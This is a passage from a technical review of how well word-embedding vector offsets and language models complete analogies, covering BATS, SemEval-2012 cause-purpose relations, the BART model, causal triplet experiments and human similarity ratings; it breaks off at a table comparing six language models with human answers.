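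Gladkova and her co-authors suggest that once a vector includes the dimensions that matter for a relation, further dimensions mostly add noise. This is plausible, since the cosine depends on every number in the vector, including those irrelevant to the question.

SVD vectors have one more setting, an exponent that controls how much weight the strongest patterns in the corpus receive. Artetxe and colleagues later studied a similar adjustment. When Drozd and colleagues varied the exponent, average accuracy changed only slightly, but accuracy on some relations changed by up to a factor of two. They decided against tuning their vectors for the highest average, because a better average would not guarantee a better result on any particular relation.

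### German, Russian and medical vocabulary

A year before BATS, Köper, Scheible and Schulte im Walde (2015) found a similar gap in English and German in *Multilingual Reliability and “Semantic” Structure of Continuous Word Spaces*. They trained CBOW vectors on 7.9 billion words of English web text and about as many in German, and translated the Google questions into German. They also wrote new questions about antonyms, synonyms and hypernyms (the "kind of" relation), using pairs on which at least four of ten online workers had agreed. Another 10,000 English questions on hypernyms and part-whole relations came from BLESS, an existing dataset. They answered the questions with Levy and Goldberg's variant of the offset method.

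| Relation | English (%) | German (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparatives | 95.4 | 69.8 |
| Superlatives | 94.8 | 37.9 |
| Common capitals | 94.0 | 82.0 |
| Present participles | 77.6 | 15.4 |
| Adjective antonyms | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| Noun synonyms | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Noun hypernyms | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Part and whole (BLESS) | 0.0 | not tested |

Dictionary relations are very hard in both languages. The English vectors still gave the right synonym for 96.2 per cent of the multiple-choice questions from a test for learners of English. Choosing among four options is much easier than searching a whole vocabulary, but the result shows that the vectors contained useful information about synonyms.

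The German column also shows that inflection is not easy in every language. German adjectives change with case, gender and number, so "schneller", "schnellere" and "schnelleren" can all translate "faster", and the search has to find the one expected form. Drozd and colleagues saw the same difficulty in Russian, where their SVD vectors, trained on 13.4 billion words, averaged 18.0 per cent on six relations between noun cases.

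*Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* (Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier, 2017) applies the BATS design to medicine. Its test, BMASS, has 25 relations from the Unified Medical Language System, an expert-curated database of medical concepts. Each relation has 50 pairs and 2,450 questions, which makes 61,250 questions in total. Many medical terms have several words, and the researchers represented each of these terms by the average of its word vectors.

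Five sets of vectors trained on biomedical abstracts had mean accuracies of 10 to 12 per cent. The standard deviation across relations was 15 to 22 points, larger than the mean. Accuracy exceeded 50 per cent on some relations, including that between a drug and its salt form, but stayed below 5 per cent on others, such as that between an anatomical structure and the whole it belongs to.

The two word-form relations in BMASS were also hard. They contain ordinary pairs like sweating : sweaty, but also pairs like predisposed : disease susceptibility, which share no stem. A category's label alone is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

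### Ambiguous words and questions with several answers

Flaws in the questions might explain some of the low scores. An ambiguous word has a single vector that mixes its meanings, and the list of accepted answers can leave out a sensible one.

Neither problem can explain much of the low accuracy on derivation. Gladkova and colleagues removed words with several parts of speech from those categories, and a question like able : unable :: usual : ? has only one correct answer. Rare words may have lowered the scores for life : lifeless and used : overused. But the words in the provide : provider category are about as frequent as those in actor : actress, and accuracy is 2 per cent for the first category and 25 per cent for the second.

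Drozd and colleagues examined the wrong answers in four BATS categories by hand, again with SVD vectors. In the category that links famous people to their occupations, 10.6 per cent of the answers were correct. Another 1.4 per cent were acceptable but not on the list, such as "theorist" for Hegel, and 1.7 per cent were errors caused by ambiguity. In the one that links members to groups, 1.0 per cent were correct, 1.75 per cent were acceptable, and 8.5 per cent were errors caused by ambiguity. For instance, given crow : murder :: fish : ?, the method returned "killing" instead of "school". Even if all these answers had counted as correct, the two scores would have risen only to about 14 and 11 per cent.

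Most of the other errors were words closely related to a word in the question. For student : class :: bird : ?, the answer was "birds" instead of "flock". In the two verb categories (follow : follows and create : recreate), ambiguity caused less than 1 per cent of the answers.

None of the four categories covers synonyms or hypernyms, the relations most likely to have several good answers. Köper and colleagues provide some evidence on these, because they also counted how often the expected word was among the ten highest-ranked candidates. Under this looser measure, the score for English noun synonyms rose from 4.3 to 29.1 per cent, so the exact-match rule had rejected many near misses. The score rose from 0.8 to 7.9 per cent for hypernyms, and only from 0.0 to 0.6 per cent for the part-whole questions.

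BMASS allows a more direct test, because about a quarter of its questions have more than one valid answer. When Newman-Griffis and colleagues accepted every valid answer instead of just one, mean accuracy rose by at most one percentage point.

They also point to a problem that longer answer lists cannot fully solve. In apricot : stone :: trumpet : ?, the first pair gives little indication of whether the answer should be the mouthpiece, the valves or the slide. They suspect that such vague examples caused some of the difficulty that Köper and colleagues observed. The objection therefore applies strongly to synonyms and loosely specified part-whole questions, but hardly at all to word-building.

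### BATS with later models

Researchers have since applied BATS to vectors from language models. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) gave each model single words and used the offset method on the resulting vectors. The table shows four of their thirteen models, including OpenAI's embedding model ada-002 and Meta's language model Llama 2. All figures are percentages.

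| Vectors | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 77.5 | 31.9 | 13.7 | 6.2 | 32.3 |
| GloVe | 72.0 | 35.1 | 26.2 | 6.0 | 34.8 |
| ada-002 | 76.1 | 67.7 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 41.2 |
| Llama 2 | 23.0 | 27.1 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 14.5 |

On average, ada-002 scores nine points higher than word2vec, but almost all of the gain comes from derivation, where it leads by 36 points. It is slightly behind on inflectional and encyclopedic relations and only 3.5 points ahead on lexicographic ones. Looking only at the averages could mislead a reader into thinking the newer vectors were better at relations in general.

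These scores are not comparable with those from 2016 because the candidate answers came from a shorter list, which contains fewer wrong answers. Mahajan and colleagues used a list of about 80,000 WordNet words, of which about 50,000 had word2vec vectors, while Drozd and colleagues searched a vocabulary of 301,949 words.

A likely reason for the jump in derivation is that newer models, unlike word2vec, split many words into pieces, so "sameness" and "madness" can share an ending. This fits an earlier result. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) found that fixed word vectors from the language model GPT-2 were poor on the other relation types but much better than other embeddings on derivation. The paper also found that pairing consistency, a measure of whether true pairs have more similar offsets than shuffled ones, was low for both semantic types.

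Language models can also complete the analogies directly from a prompt, without vector arithmetic. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most probable continuations. The small, eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 99.4 per cent on inflectional relations, 95.7 on derivational, 87.4 on encyclopedic and 67.0 on lexicographic. GPT-2 scored 83.4, 59.0, 27.4 and 32.2, in the same order. Llama's scores vary considerably less across the four types, but lexicographic relations are its weakest, even with five answers allowed.

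In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested whether a simple mathematical rule can describe each relation inside a language model. They multiplied a word's vector from a middle layer of GPT-J by a matrix specific to the relation. The result matched the model's own top prediction in 90 per cent of cases for 14 inflectional and derivational relations, and in 40 per cent for the rest. Adding a fixed vector instead, which is closer to the offset method, failed on the relations of word form. Inflection and derivation may therefore follow a regular rule in such a model, but one that a single offset does not capture.

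In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026), Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara extended BATS to 100 pairs per relation. They joined the two vectors of each pair end to end and looked for a matrix that maps related pairs to zero but keeps unrelated pairs away from zero. With GloVe and two language models, the error was zero for inflectional and derivational relations, 0.45 to 0.47 for encyclopedic ones and 0.81 to 0.92 for lexicographic ones.

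The zeros are weak evidence that the embeddings represent derivation well. A joined GloVe vector has 600 numbers, and no derivational category had more than 202 related pairs. With so few pairs, a suitable matrix exists for almost any set of vectors, even random ones, as long as each word has only one partner. The paper reports no test on pairs left out of the fitting.

The larger errors also depend partly on the word lists. Suppose that car : engine, car : wheel and bicycle : wheel are all related pairs. A matrix that sends these three to zero must do the same to bicycle : engine, because

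(bicycle, engine) = (bicycle, wheel) + (car, engine) − (car, wheel).

A perfect fit is then impossible with any embedding, since a bicycle has no engine.

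## Cause and effect among ten classes of meaning

The Google set and BATS have no questions about cause and effect. The main evidence on causal word pairs comes from SemEval-2012 Task 2, a competition dataset that covers 79 relations in ten classes. One class is cause-purpose, with pairs such as joke : laughter and hunger : eat. Word vectors do worse on this class than on some others, such as the one that includes farmer : tractor, but much better than on opposites, so the results do not show a special weakness with causes.

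### How people graded the word pairs

David Jurgens and three colleagues built the dataset with online workers. A first group read a short description of a relation, such as "Y is a kind/type/instance of X", and three or four example pairs, then wrote more pairs of the same kind. They produced 3,218 different pairs, or about 41 per relation.

A second group of workers judged how well the pairs illustrated the relation. Each question showed four pairs, and the worker picked the best and worst examples. About 50,000 answers yielded a typicality ranking for every relation. For the "kind of" relation, weapon : spear and tree : oak rank high, while school : university and politician : senator rank low. *Formal Description of BART Model*, a supplement to a later paper that used the data, lists the five most typical pairs for cause and effect as loss : grief, injury : pain, disease : sickness, explosion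 : damage and accident : damage.

The cause-purpose class covers more than cause and effect. In hunger : eat, eating is a response to hunger, and in cook : eat, eating is the goal of cooking. The classes contain about eight relations each on average, so a score for cause-purpose is itself an average and may hide differences in accuracy between causes and purposes.

### Ranking pairs and completing analogies

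The competition asked for programs that could reproduce the typicality rankings. The usual measure of success is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pair i. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a program ranked the five causal pairs above but swapped the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four pairs would be one place out, so ρ would be 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

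In the ranking task, the program is given both words of every pair and only needs to put about 41 pairs in order, whereas to complete the analogy joke : laughter :: injury : ?, the offset method has to rank "pain" above every other word in the vocabulary. If typical pairs have slightly more similar offsets than untypical ones, the correlation will be positive, but that tendency is far too weak to pick out "pain" from the vocabulary.

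However, ranking differs from completion in more than difficulty. Plurals have very regular offsets, but it hardly makes sense to call dollar : dollars a more typical plural than student : students. A relation could therefore have high completion accuracy and a low rank correlation. Nor does a correlation of 0.36 mean that 36 per cent of the answers are right.

### Rankings from offsets in 2013

*Combining Heterogeneous Models for Measuring Relational Similarity* (Zhila, Yih and colleagues, 2013) used vector offsets to rank the SemEval pairs. The vectors had 1,600 numbers per word and came from a recurrent network trained on 320 million words of broadcast news, not from word2vec, although Mikolov was on the team.

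To score a pair c : d, they compared its offset with that of each example pair a : b,

cos(b − a, d − c),

and averaged the results. This differs from the offset method, which uses the cosine between b − a + c and d. The dot products in the two formulas are

(b − a) · (d − c) = b·d − a·d − b·c + a·c

(b − a + c) · d = b·d − a·d + c·d.

The second formula contains c·d, which raises the score of pairs whose two words have similar vectors. That helps with walk and walked, but there is less reason to expect joke and laughter to have similar vectors. The first formula lacks this term, although the similarity of c and d still affects the length of d − c. On the semantic relations, Zhila and colleagues found that comparing offsets directly raised the rank correlation by about 18 per cent in relative terms.

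They used ten of the 79 relations for development and tested their methods on the other 69. For the offset comparison, the table gives first the rank correlation and then the percentage of the workers' best and worst choices that the method reproduced. A random baseline scored 31.2 on the second measure. The last column gives the rank correlation for a larger system that combined offsets with other sources of information.

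| Class | Example | Offsets, correlation | Offsets, choices (%) | Combined system, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case relations | farmer : tractor | 0.503 | 54.3 | 0.473 |
| Space-time | library : book | 0.439 | 50.0 | 0.443 |
| Attribute | beggar : poor | 0.431 | 47.9 | 0.406 |
| **Cause-purpose** | joke : laughter | **0.362** | **45.3** | **0.296** |
| Class inclusion | flower : tulip | 0.350 | 46.7 | 0.519 |
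| Part-whole | car : engine | 0.317 | 43.9 | 0.329 |
| Reference | siren : danger | 0.301 | 45.7 | 0.208 |
| Similar | car : auto | 0.254 | 38.5 | 0.303 |
| Non-attribute | fire : cold | 0.195 | 38.7 | 0.296 |
| Contrast | old : young | 0.063 | 33.6 | 0.268 |
| Average of 69 relations | | 0.324 | 44.5 | 0.353 |

Case relations link the participants in an action, such as a user and a tool. Non-attribute pairs join a thing to a quality it lacks.

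Cause-purpose ranks fourth of the ten classes by rank correlation and sixth by the other measure, slightly above the average on both. That small lead means little, because each class has only about seven test relations and there is no margin of error for individual classes. The gaps are larger to the best class, case relations (0.14 higher), and the worst, contrast (0.30 lower).

Offsets also did better on cause-purpose than any other method in the comparison. One of the other methods was a classifier based on the words that appeared between the two members of a pair in 20 gigabytes of text, like "such as" in "X such as Y". Its correlation for cause-purpose was 0.234.

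The combined system averages 0.029 higher than offsets alone but scores lower on four classes. One of them is cause-purpose, where it scores 0.066 lower, so offsets alone would be the better choice for studying causes.

As with BATS, the choice of relations affects the average. With the same vectors and method, offsets had a mean correlation of 0.234 on the ten development relations and 0.324 on the 69 test relations.

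These rankings are a poor guide to accuracy on analogy questions. Contrast comes last here, yet opposites such as up : down were the easiest lexicographic relation in BATS for the SVD vectors. Part-whole pairs have a near-average correlation of 0.317, but Köper and colleagues' vectors completed none of their part-whole analogies correctly. The comparison is rough because the vectors and word lists differ. Still, cause-purpose could have a middling rank correlation and very low accuracy on analogy questions built from the same pairs.

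### People's ratings of relational similarity

Typicality is an imperfect measure of relational similarity. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) point out in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* that it also reflects how readily people come up with the words. The workers were encouraged to think about the relation in general, so their choices may have had little to do with how closely a pair resembled the specific examples. Chen and her co-authors therefore asked people to compare the relations in two pairs directly. This experiment is also Experiment 2 in *Parallelograms revisited*.

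The researchers took one relation from each class. For cause-purpose they used cause and effect itself, so this experiment comes closer to testing causes than the class average does. They drew 30 word pairs at random for each relation and compared every pair with every other pair in that relation, which gave 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 comparisons per relation, or 4,350 across all ten. They also made 925 comparisons between pairs from different relations in the same class and 925 between pairs from different classes, for a total of 6,200.

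After exclusions for inattention, 665 participants remained. Each rated 100 comparisons between word pairs from 1 (extremely different) to 7 (extremely similar), and every comparison received at least ten ratings. The mean rating was 5.01 when the two pairs had the same relation, 4.02 when they had different relations from the same class, and 2.70 when their relations came from different classes. People evidently noticed the relations, but they did not rate all examples of a relation as equally similar.

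Chen and her colleagues then calculated the similarity of the offsets, using Google's pretrained word2vec vectors and GloVe vectors trained on web text. One measure was the cosine between the two offsets, r₁ and r₂. The other was 1 − ‖r₁ − r₂‖, which also depends on the offsets' lengths and is therefore closer to the 1973 parallelogram model. For each class, they correlated these values with the average ratings. They left out comparisons between classes, so a high correlation required finer distinctions than telling a cause from an opposite.

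The correlations varied considerably between classes. Cosine similarity did best on case relations, represented here by agent and instrument pairs such as farmer : tractor. It failed completely on the similar, contrast and non-attribute classes. The distance measure did very well on space-time. It also improved the results for contrast and non-attribute, though they remained low compared with most other classes.

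Differences in the reliability of the ratings did not appear to explain why the models performed better on some classes than on others. Peterson and colleagues measured reliability by repeatedly splitting the ratings in half at random and correlating the halves. They checked this because disagreement among the raters could have produced such a pattern, since no model can predict ratings that are mostly noise.

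Both papers present the class correlations in a bar chart, but in discussing it they do not name cause-purpose as a success or a failure. With the cosine measure, cause-purpose did worse than case relations but was not one of the three complete failures. This result therefore gives no reason to group causes with opposites or synonyms.

This agrees well with the 2013 rankings. Case relations were best in both studies, and the three classes on which cosine similarity failed had the three lowest correlations in Zhila and colleagues' table. The studies used different vectors and different kinds of human judgement, but they drew on the same collection of word pairs, so any peculiarities of those pairs could have affected both.

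There is thus reasonable evidence that offsets capture causes less well than one other class, case relations. The 2013 figures do not show that offsets capture causes worse than the average semantic relation. In those figures, offsets do slightly better on causes than on the average.

All ten classes concern meaning, so these studies cannot show how causes compare with plurals or verb forms. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, combined semantic and grammatical relations in one dataset of 12,458 word pairs and 15 relations, including 249 cause-purpose pairs from SemEval. They grouped the offsets automatically and checked whether the groups matched the relations. The best vectors, from word2vec, scored about 0.36 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Grammatical relations formed clearer groups than semantic ones, and the groups for plurals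 and verb forms were especially compact.

Vylomova and colleagues also trained classifiers to name a word pair's relation from its offset. Accuracy was very high when every pair belonged to one of the known relations. When they added random word pairs, many of which had none of these relations, the classifiers did poorly until they were also trained on artificial counterexamples. Recognising whether two words are related at all is evidently a separate problem, which the typicality rankings hardly test.

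### Learning a relation from twenty examples

Raw offsets weight every number in the vectors equally, whatever the relation. A model can instead learn from labelled pairs which numbers matter for causes and which for opposites. Lu, Wu and Holyoak (2019) developed such a model, Bayesian Analogy with Relational Transformations (BART), in *Emergence of analogy from relation learning*. It starts from word2vec vectors of 300 numbers and learns each of the 79 SemEval relations separately.

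For each relation, the training data were 20 highly typical pairs and, as counterexamples, 64 to 74 pairs from other classes. BART learned from these in three stages.

The first stage deals with a difficulty that is easiest to see with opposites. Love and hate differ in emotion, while rich and poor differ in wealth, so the two offsets may have little in common. In an invented space whose three numbers stand for emotion, wealth and formality, suppose the differences are

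love − hate = (4, 0, 1) and rich − poor = (0, 4, 1).

Their cosine is 1/17, or 0.06. Sorting each list from largest to smallest turns both into (4, 1, 0), and the cosine becomes 1. BART appends a sorted copy of the differences to the original ones, which makes 600 numbers instead of 300.

In the second stage, a form of logistic regression selects the differences that best separate the examples from the counterexamples. On average, it kept 127 of the 600 differences.

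The third stage learns how much weight to give the selected numbers of each word. If f is the list of these numbers for both words and w the list of weights, the probability that the pair has the relation is

P(relation | f, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · f)).

BART starts with the second-stage weights β for the first word and −β for the second word, so w · f initially equals β · (f₁ − f₂), a weighted offset. Training can then change the two words' weights separately. The model averages its predictions over many plausible sets of weights, which reduces the risk of overfitting to 20 examples.

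BART gives each new word pair 79 probabilities, one for each relation. It compares two pairs by taking the cosine between their lists of probabilities instead of between their raw offsets.

BART's probabilities correlated with people's typicality rankings at 0.81 on average, ranging from 0.65 to 0.91 over the 79 relations. The correlation was 0.34 for raw word2vec offsets and 0.41 for the best earlier method. Random halves of the human data correlated with each other at 0.83, so BART seemed close to the highest correlation the data allowed.

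That comparison flatters BART, because the pairs it ranked included its own 20 positive training examples, chosen from the most typical. Suppose that a program had merely memorised those 20. It would put them first, in random order, and the other 21 or so after them, also in random order. If the memorised pairs were exactly the most typical ones and made up a share p of the list, the expected correlation would be about

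ρ = 3p(1 − p),

which is 0.75 for 20 pairs out of 41. Most of the 0.81 could therefore come from memory. The correlation for the untrained pairs alone would be a much better test.

Some evidence suggests that BART did more than memorise. With just four positive examples, it ranked the pairs clearly better than raw offsets did. By the same formula, memorising four of the 41 pairs would give only 0.26, less than the 0.34 for the offsets.

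The analogy test in the same paper was fairer, since 94 per cent of its word pairs were new to BART. It has 80 questions with two options each, such as "halibut" or "water" for insect : bee :: fish : ?. Word2vec offsets scored 69 per cent, while BART and a group of 57 people both scored 84 per cent. But the questions cover only categories, functions, opposites and synonyms, so the test does not show whether BART's advantage extends to cause and effect.

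Lu and colleagues also tested the model with parts removed. Performance on the analogy test fell by 9 per cent without the sorted differences and by 24 per cent without the original ones. The larger drop is not surprising, because sorting discards the information about which features differ, and any two long lists of numbers look fairly alike once sorted. A small neural network trained on the same labelled pairs scored 51 per cent, worse than raw offsets and close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the labels alone were not enough.

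BART again did best on the 2017 similarity ratings. *Predicting Human Judgments of Relational Similarity* (Snefjella, Ichien and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.46 for BART over all the comparisons together, 0.34 for the best layer of the language model GPT-2, and a lower figure for word2vec. BART had an advantage here too, because it had learned its relations from the same collection of word pairs. The ratings also included comparisons between classes, so a model can raise its correlation by telling the classes apart, even if it cannot distinguish good causal analogies from poor ones.

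### Chains of three causes

The ratings are a poor test of whether a model can tell cause from effect, because people had generally written the cause first. The group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that developed BART later ran an experiment in which the order mattered (Linford et al., 2022, *Impact of Semantic Representations on Analogical Mapping with Transitive Relations*).

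Each problem showed three words in a fixed order, such as clothing : sweater : turtleneck, and three more in a scrambled order, such as dog, mammal and beagle. Participants had to arrange the second set to match the first. Solving a problem requires all three words, because a single pair can match in more than one way. Mammal : dog could correspond to clothing : sweater or to sweater : turtleneck, since the first word in each pair is the broader category.

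There were three types of problem. Category triplets went from general to specific, as above. Order triplets formed a sequence, such as second : minute : hour or penny : nickel : quarter. Causal triplets formed a chain, such as lightning : fire : smoke. Each type had eight triplets, which could be combined into 56 problems. Each of the 534 people in the final sample solved one problem of every type. Three words have six possible orders, so guessing would succeed 17 per cent of the time.

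People arranged all three words correctly in 77 per cent of order problems, 69 per cent of category problems and 48 per cent of causal problems. If they had relied only on the logical form of the relations, the three types should have been about equally hard, because all are transitive (if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C). Linford and colleagues concluded that the meaning of the relation matters as well.

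They tested six models on the same problems. The simplest joined a triplet's three word2vec offsets (first word to second, second to third and first to third) into one vector. It tried all six orders of the scrambled words and chose the one with the highest cosine. Two others put the words in a sentence and took the sentence's vector from BERT, a language model that adjusts each word's vector to its context. For causal triplets, one version of the sentence was "A causes B, which causes C". The remaining models used BART's relation vectors, or replaced the search through six orders with a matching procedure that compared the words themselves as well as their relations.

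| Solver | Category (%) | Order (%) | Causal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69 | 77 | 48 |
| BART, trying all six orders | 75 | 52 | not above chance |
| BART with the matching procedure | 71 | 39 | 29 |
| Word2vec offsets, either procedure | 23–41 | about 30 | not above chance |
| BERT, either sentence | 23–41 | about chance | not above chance |

The figures of 23 to 41 per cent are the range for all four models without BART.

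This is the clearest failure of offsets on causal word pairs in these studies. Even BART, after training on labelled examples of causes, solved only about 16 of the 56 problems (29 per cent). Telling BERT that the relation was causal did not help either, at least with this way of reading its vectors.

People also found the causal problems hardest, so the low scores are not evidence of a weakness specific to vectors. The best model was further behind people on order (25 percentage points) than on causes (19 points).

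The causal triplets may also have been less uniform than the others. In salt : thirst : drink, the second step resembles hunger : eat, which SemEval classifies separately from cause and effect, as a cause and a compensatory action. A category triplet, by contrast, repeats the same step from general to specific. With only eight triplets per type, a few inconsistent ones could noticeably lower the causal score for both people and models.

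Linford and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference between the types. People may have ready-made knowledge of scales, such as sizes and amounts, that makes order easy to recognise. Causal knowledge may take a different form, learned partly by intervening in the world, that comparing word vectors would not capture. The results are compatible with this idea, but the experiment did not test it.

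### Vectors trained on causes, and language models

Word2vec treats all of a word's neighbours the same, whether they name its cause, its effect or something that just tends to occur in the same story. *Creating Causal Embeddings for Question Answering with Minimal Supervision* (2016) describes a method that trains word vectors only on pairs of causes and effects, with the effect taking the place of the neighbouring words. A program collects these pairs from text using phrases such as "X causes Y".

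The researchers tested the models on ranking causal pairs above pairs with other relations and on finding answers to causal questions. Adding the causal models significantly improved results on both tasks. Standard vectors trained on the same material lacked some of the information in the causal models, so ordinary training apparently leaves out something useful about causes. This comparison does not show whether it leaves out more about causes than about other relations.

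*Causal Discovery Using Proxy Variables* (2017) examines how to decide which of two words names the cause, as with virus and flu. It reports that searching its corpus for phrases stating a causal link gave extremely sparse results, because such a phrase is available only when both words occur in the same sentence. Word vectors avoid that limitation, since each word's vector can be learned from sentences that do not contain the other word.

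For offsets, the direction of a causal pair is a matter of sign. Reversing one of the two pairs gives

cos(b − a, c − d) = −cos(b − a, d − c).

If causal pairs had a consistent offset, a positive cosine between a new pair's offset and those of known examples would indicate that the cause came first, and a negative one that it came second. Word2vec offsets failed on the causal triplets, which suggests that they are too inconsistent for this to work reliably, at least for causal chains.

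More recently, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models by having them supply the missing word in analogies. The twenty SemEval relations tested included the causal relations joke : laughter and hunger : eat. In one published example, enigma : puzzlement :: explosion : ?, the first word brings about the second. The models produced "shock", which people rated 6.38 out of 7 for how well it preserved the relation. The best human answer, "chaos", was rated 5.62.

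The SemEval workers ranked explosion : damage among the most typical examples of cause and effect. An explosion can also cause shock and chaos, so exact matching would reject some sensible answers to causal questions, as it did with synonyms.

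## People and large language models completing the same analogies

People often disagree about how to complete an analogy. Peterson and colleagues collected about 30 human answers to each of more than 800 questions, and on average the most popular answer to a question made up about half of the responses. If only that answer counted as correct, a typical person would score about 50 per cent.

The researchers tested whether the parallelogram model predicts the answers people give. It predicted them slightly less well than a rule that uses only the third word of the question. Liu and colleagues later put the same questions to six large language models and came to a more favourable view of the parallelogram model, arguing that people prefer analogies that fit it even though they often fail to produce them.

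### The human answers

The 2020 questions came from three sources.

| Questions | Example | People | Average share of the most popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in near and far versions | answer : riddle :: key : ? | 61 | 55% |
| 178 on five relations, such as "kept in" | wrench : toolbox :: goldfish : ? | 117 | 53% |
| 600 on 20 SemEval relations | lateness : hurry :: tiredness : ? | 308 | 47% |

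In the first set, each opening pair appears once with a pair from a similar subject (solution : problem) and once with a pair from a distant one (key : lock). The SemEval questions cover two relations from each of the ten classes. Agreement on these questions varied widely, with the most popular answer making up 6 per cent of answers to one question and 100 per cent to another.

### Choosing a word close to the third one

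Peterson and colleagues compared three rules for answering a : b :: c : ?. The parallelogram rule ranks every word by its cosine similarity to b − a + c. The similarity rule ranks words by their similarity to c alone. The nearest-neighbour rule, which Sadler and Shoben proposed in 1993, looks for words near c if a is closer to b than to c, and for words near b otherwise.

Each rule ranked the whole vocabulary, which had 3 million entries for word2vec and about 2.2 million for GloVe. A rule was better if it ranked people's answers nearer the top. The researchers left out answers that only one person gave to a question.

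The similarity rule and the parallelogram rule often ranked the same human answer differently. When they did, the similarity rule ranked it higher 53.92 per cent of the time with word2vec and 56.76 per cent with GloVe. The nearest-neighbour rule was no better than the parallelogram rule with word2vec and came between the other two with GloVe.

These margins are narrow, and the significance test treats answers as independent although many belong to the same question. Still, the parallelogram ought to have won easily, because the similarity rule does not use the first pair. It gives cat : kitten :: dog : ? and cat : meow :: dog : ? the same ranking of answers. The parallelogram did better on the most popular answers, where its median rank was slightly, but not significantly, better than the similarity rule's.

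According to the 2020 paper, GloVe captured around 80 per cent of people's responses with its first response, but this figure almost certainly refers to a larger set of top-ranked words. With the same vectors, Liu and colleagues found that the parallelogram's top-ranked word matched a human completion only 4.8 per cent of the time, while about 78 per cent of human answers were in the top 0.1 per cent of the vocabulary, or roughly 2,200 words.

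### Similarity that depends on order

People completing analogies may rely on word similarity because it is easier to judge than a relation. Peterson and colleagues therefore also collected the ratings of relational similarity described in the section on cause and effect. They then tested two properties that any distance must have, regardless of which vectors are used.

One is symmetry. The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and the cosine between two offsets is the same in either order:

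cos(r₁, r₂) = cos(r₂, r₁).

If relational similarity works like this, the order in which a person sees two word pairs should not matter. The researchers drew 500 comparisons at random from the SemEval pairs. Participants saw one pair, thought about how its words were related, then saw the other pair and rated from 1 to 7 how similar the two relations were. About 50 people rated each comparison in each order.

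The mean rating was 4.76 when angry : smile came before exhausted : run, and 2.36 in the opposite order. The researchers suggest that people who start with angry : smile think of anger as making a person reluctant to smile, just as exhaustion makes a person reluctant to run. Those who start with exhausted : run may instead think of running as the cause of the exhaustion, and the analogy then fails because smiling does not cause anger.

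Of the 500 comparisons, 75 showed a significant difference between the two orders, while chance alone would produce about 25. The excess of 50 is hard to attribute to chance and suggests a real effect in roughly one comparison in ten. The true share may be higher, since 50 ratings per order could easily be too few to detect a small difference. Most of the individual examples are uncertain, however, because only three would pass the strictest correction for running 500 tests (a p-value below 0.0001).

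Word vectors cannot reproduce this effect because exhausted : run has the same offset whichever relation the reader has in mind. Training better vectors would not help. BART learns the relations from labelled examples, but this would not help either, because it also compares fixed lists of numbers by their cosine.

### The triangle inequality

Distances must also satisfy the triangle inequality,

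d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z),

which means that a detour through y can never be shorter than the direct route from x to z. If x is close to y and y is close to z, then x cannot be very far from z. The angles between offsets obey the same rule. If two offsets each lie within 30 degrees of a third, they are at most 60 degrees apart.

Peterson and colleagues wrote twelve sets of three word pairs that they expected to break this rule. One set was nurse : patient, mother : baby and frog : tadpole. A mother looks after her baby as a nurse looks after a patient, and mother and baby are also adult and young, like frog and tadpole. The nurse and frog pairs share neither relation. Sixty people rated the quality of the analogies from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 5.55 for nurse and mother, 6.35 for mother and frog, and 2.45 for nurse and frog.

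To convert ratings into distances, the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 and assumed that similarity falls off exponentially with distance, s = e^(−d), a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard had proposed. Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the inequality becomes

s(x, z) ≥ s(x, y) × s(y, z).

For this example the rescaled ratings are 0.76, 0.89 and 0.24. The similarity between nurse : patient and frog : tadpole should be at least the product of the first two, 0.68, which is almost three times the 0.24 that people reported. Nine of the twelve sets broke the rule by a statistically significant amount at the 95 per cent level.

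The researchers chose the twelve sets to produce violations, so the experiment does not show how common violations are. The result also depends on how ratings are converted to distances. With a simpler conversion, distance = 7 − rating, the three distances are 1.45, 0.65 and 4.55, which still break the rule. But adding 2.45 or more to every distance between different pairs would remove the violation. The symmetry result is stronger because it needs no conversion.

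Both experiments rely on word pairs that have more than one relation. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not rule out every use of vectors. A model could first use the context to determine which relation is meant, then compare the two pairs.

### Six language models

Liu and colleagues used 846 of the questions, 588 of them from SemEval. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini and four models with open weights: DeepSeek-V3.1, two sizes of Qwen3, and Gemma-3-27B. Each model answered every question ten times for each of four prompt wordings. This produced 203,040 answers to compare with the 26,265 human answers from 2020.

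The researchers then recruited 390 American adults to judge the quality of the answers, and excluded 13 per cent for inattention. The judges rated 4,048 completed analogies, all based on the SemEval questions, for how similar the relation in the second pair was to that in the first, again from 1 to 7. Every analogy received eight to ten ratings. When averaging the ratings, the researchers weighted each answer by how often people or the model had given it.

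| Model | Rating gap, all answers | Rating gap, most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +0.18 | not significant |
| o4-mini | +0.17 | not significant |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.15 | not significant |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.13 | not significant |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.08 | −0.08 |
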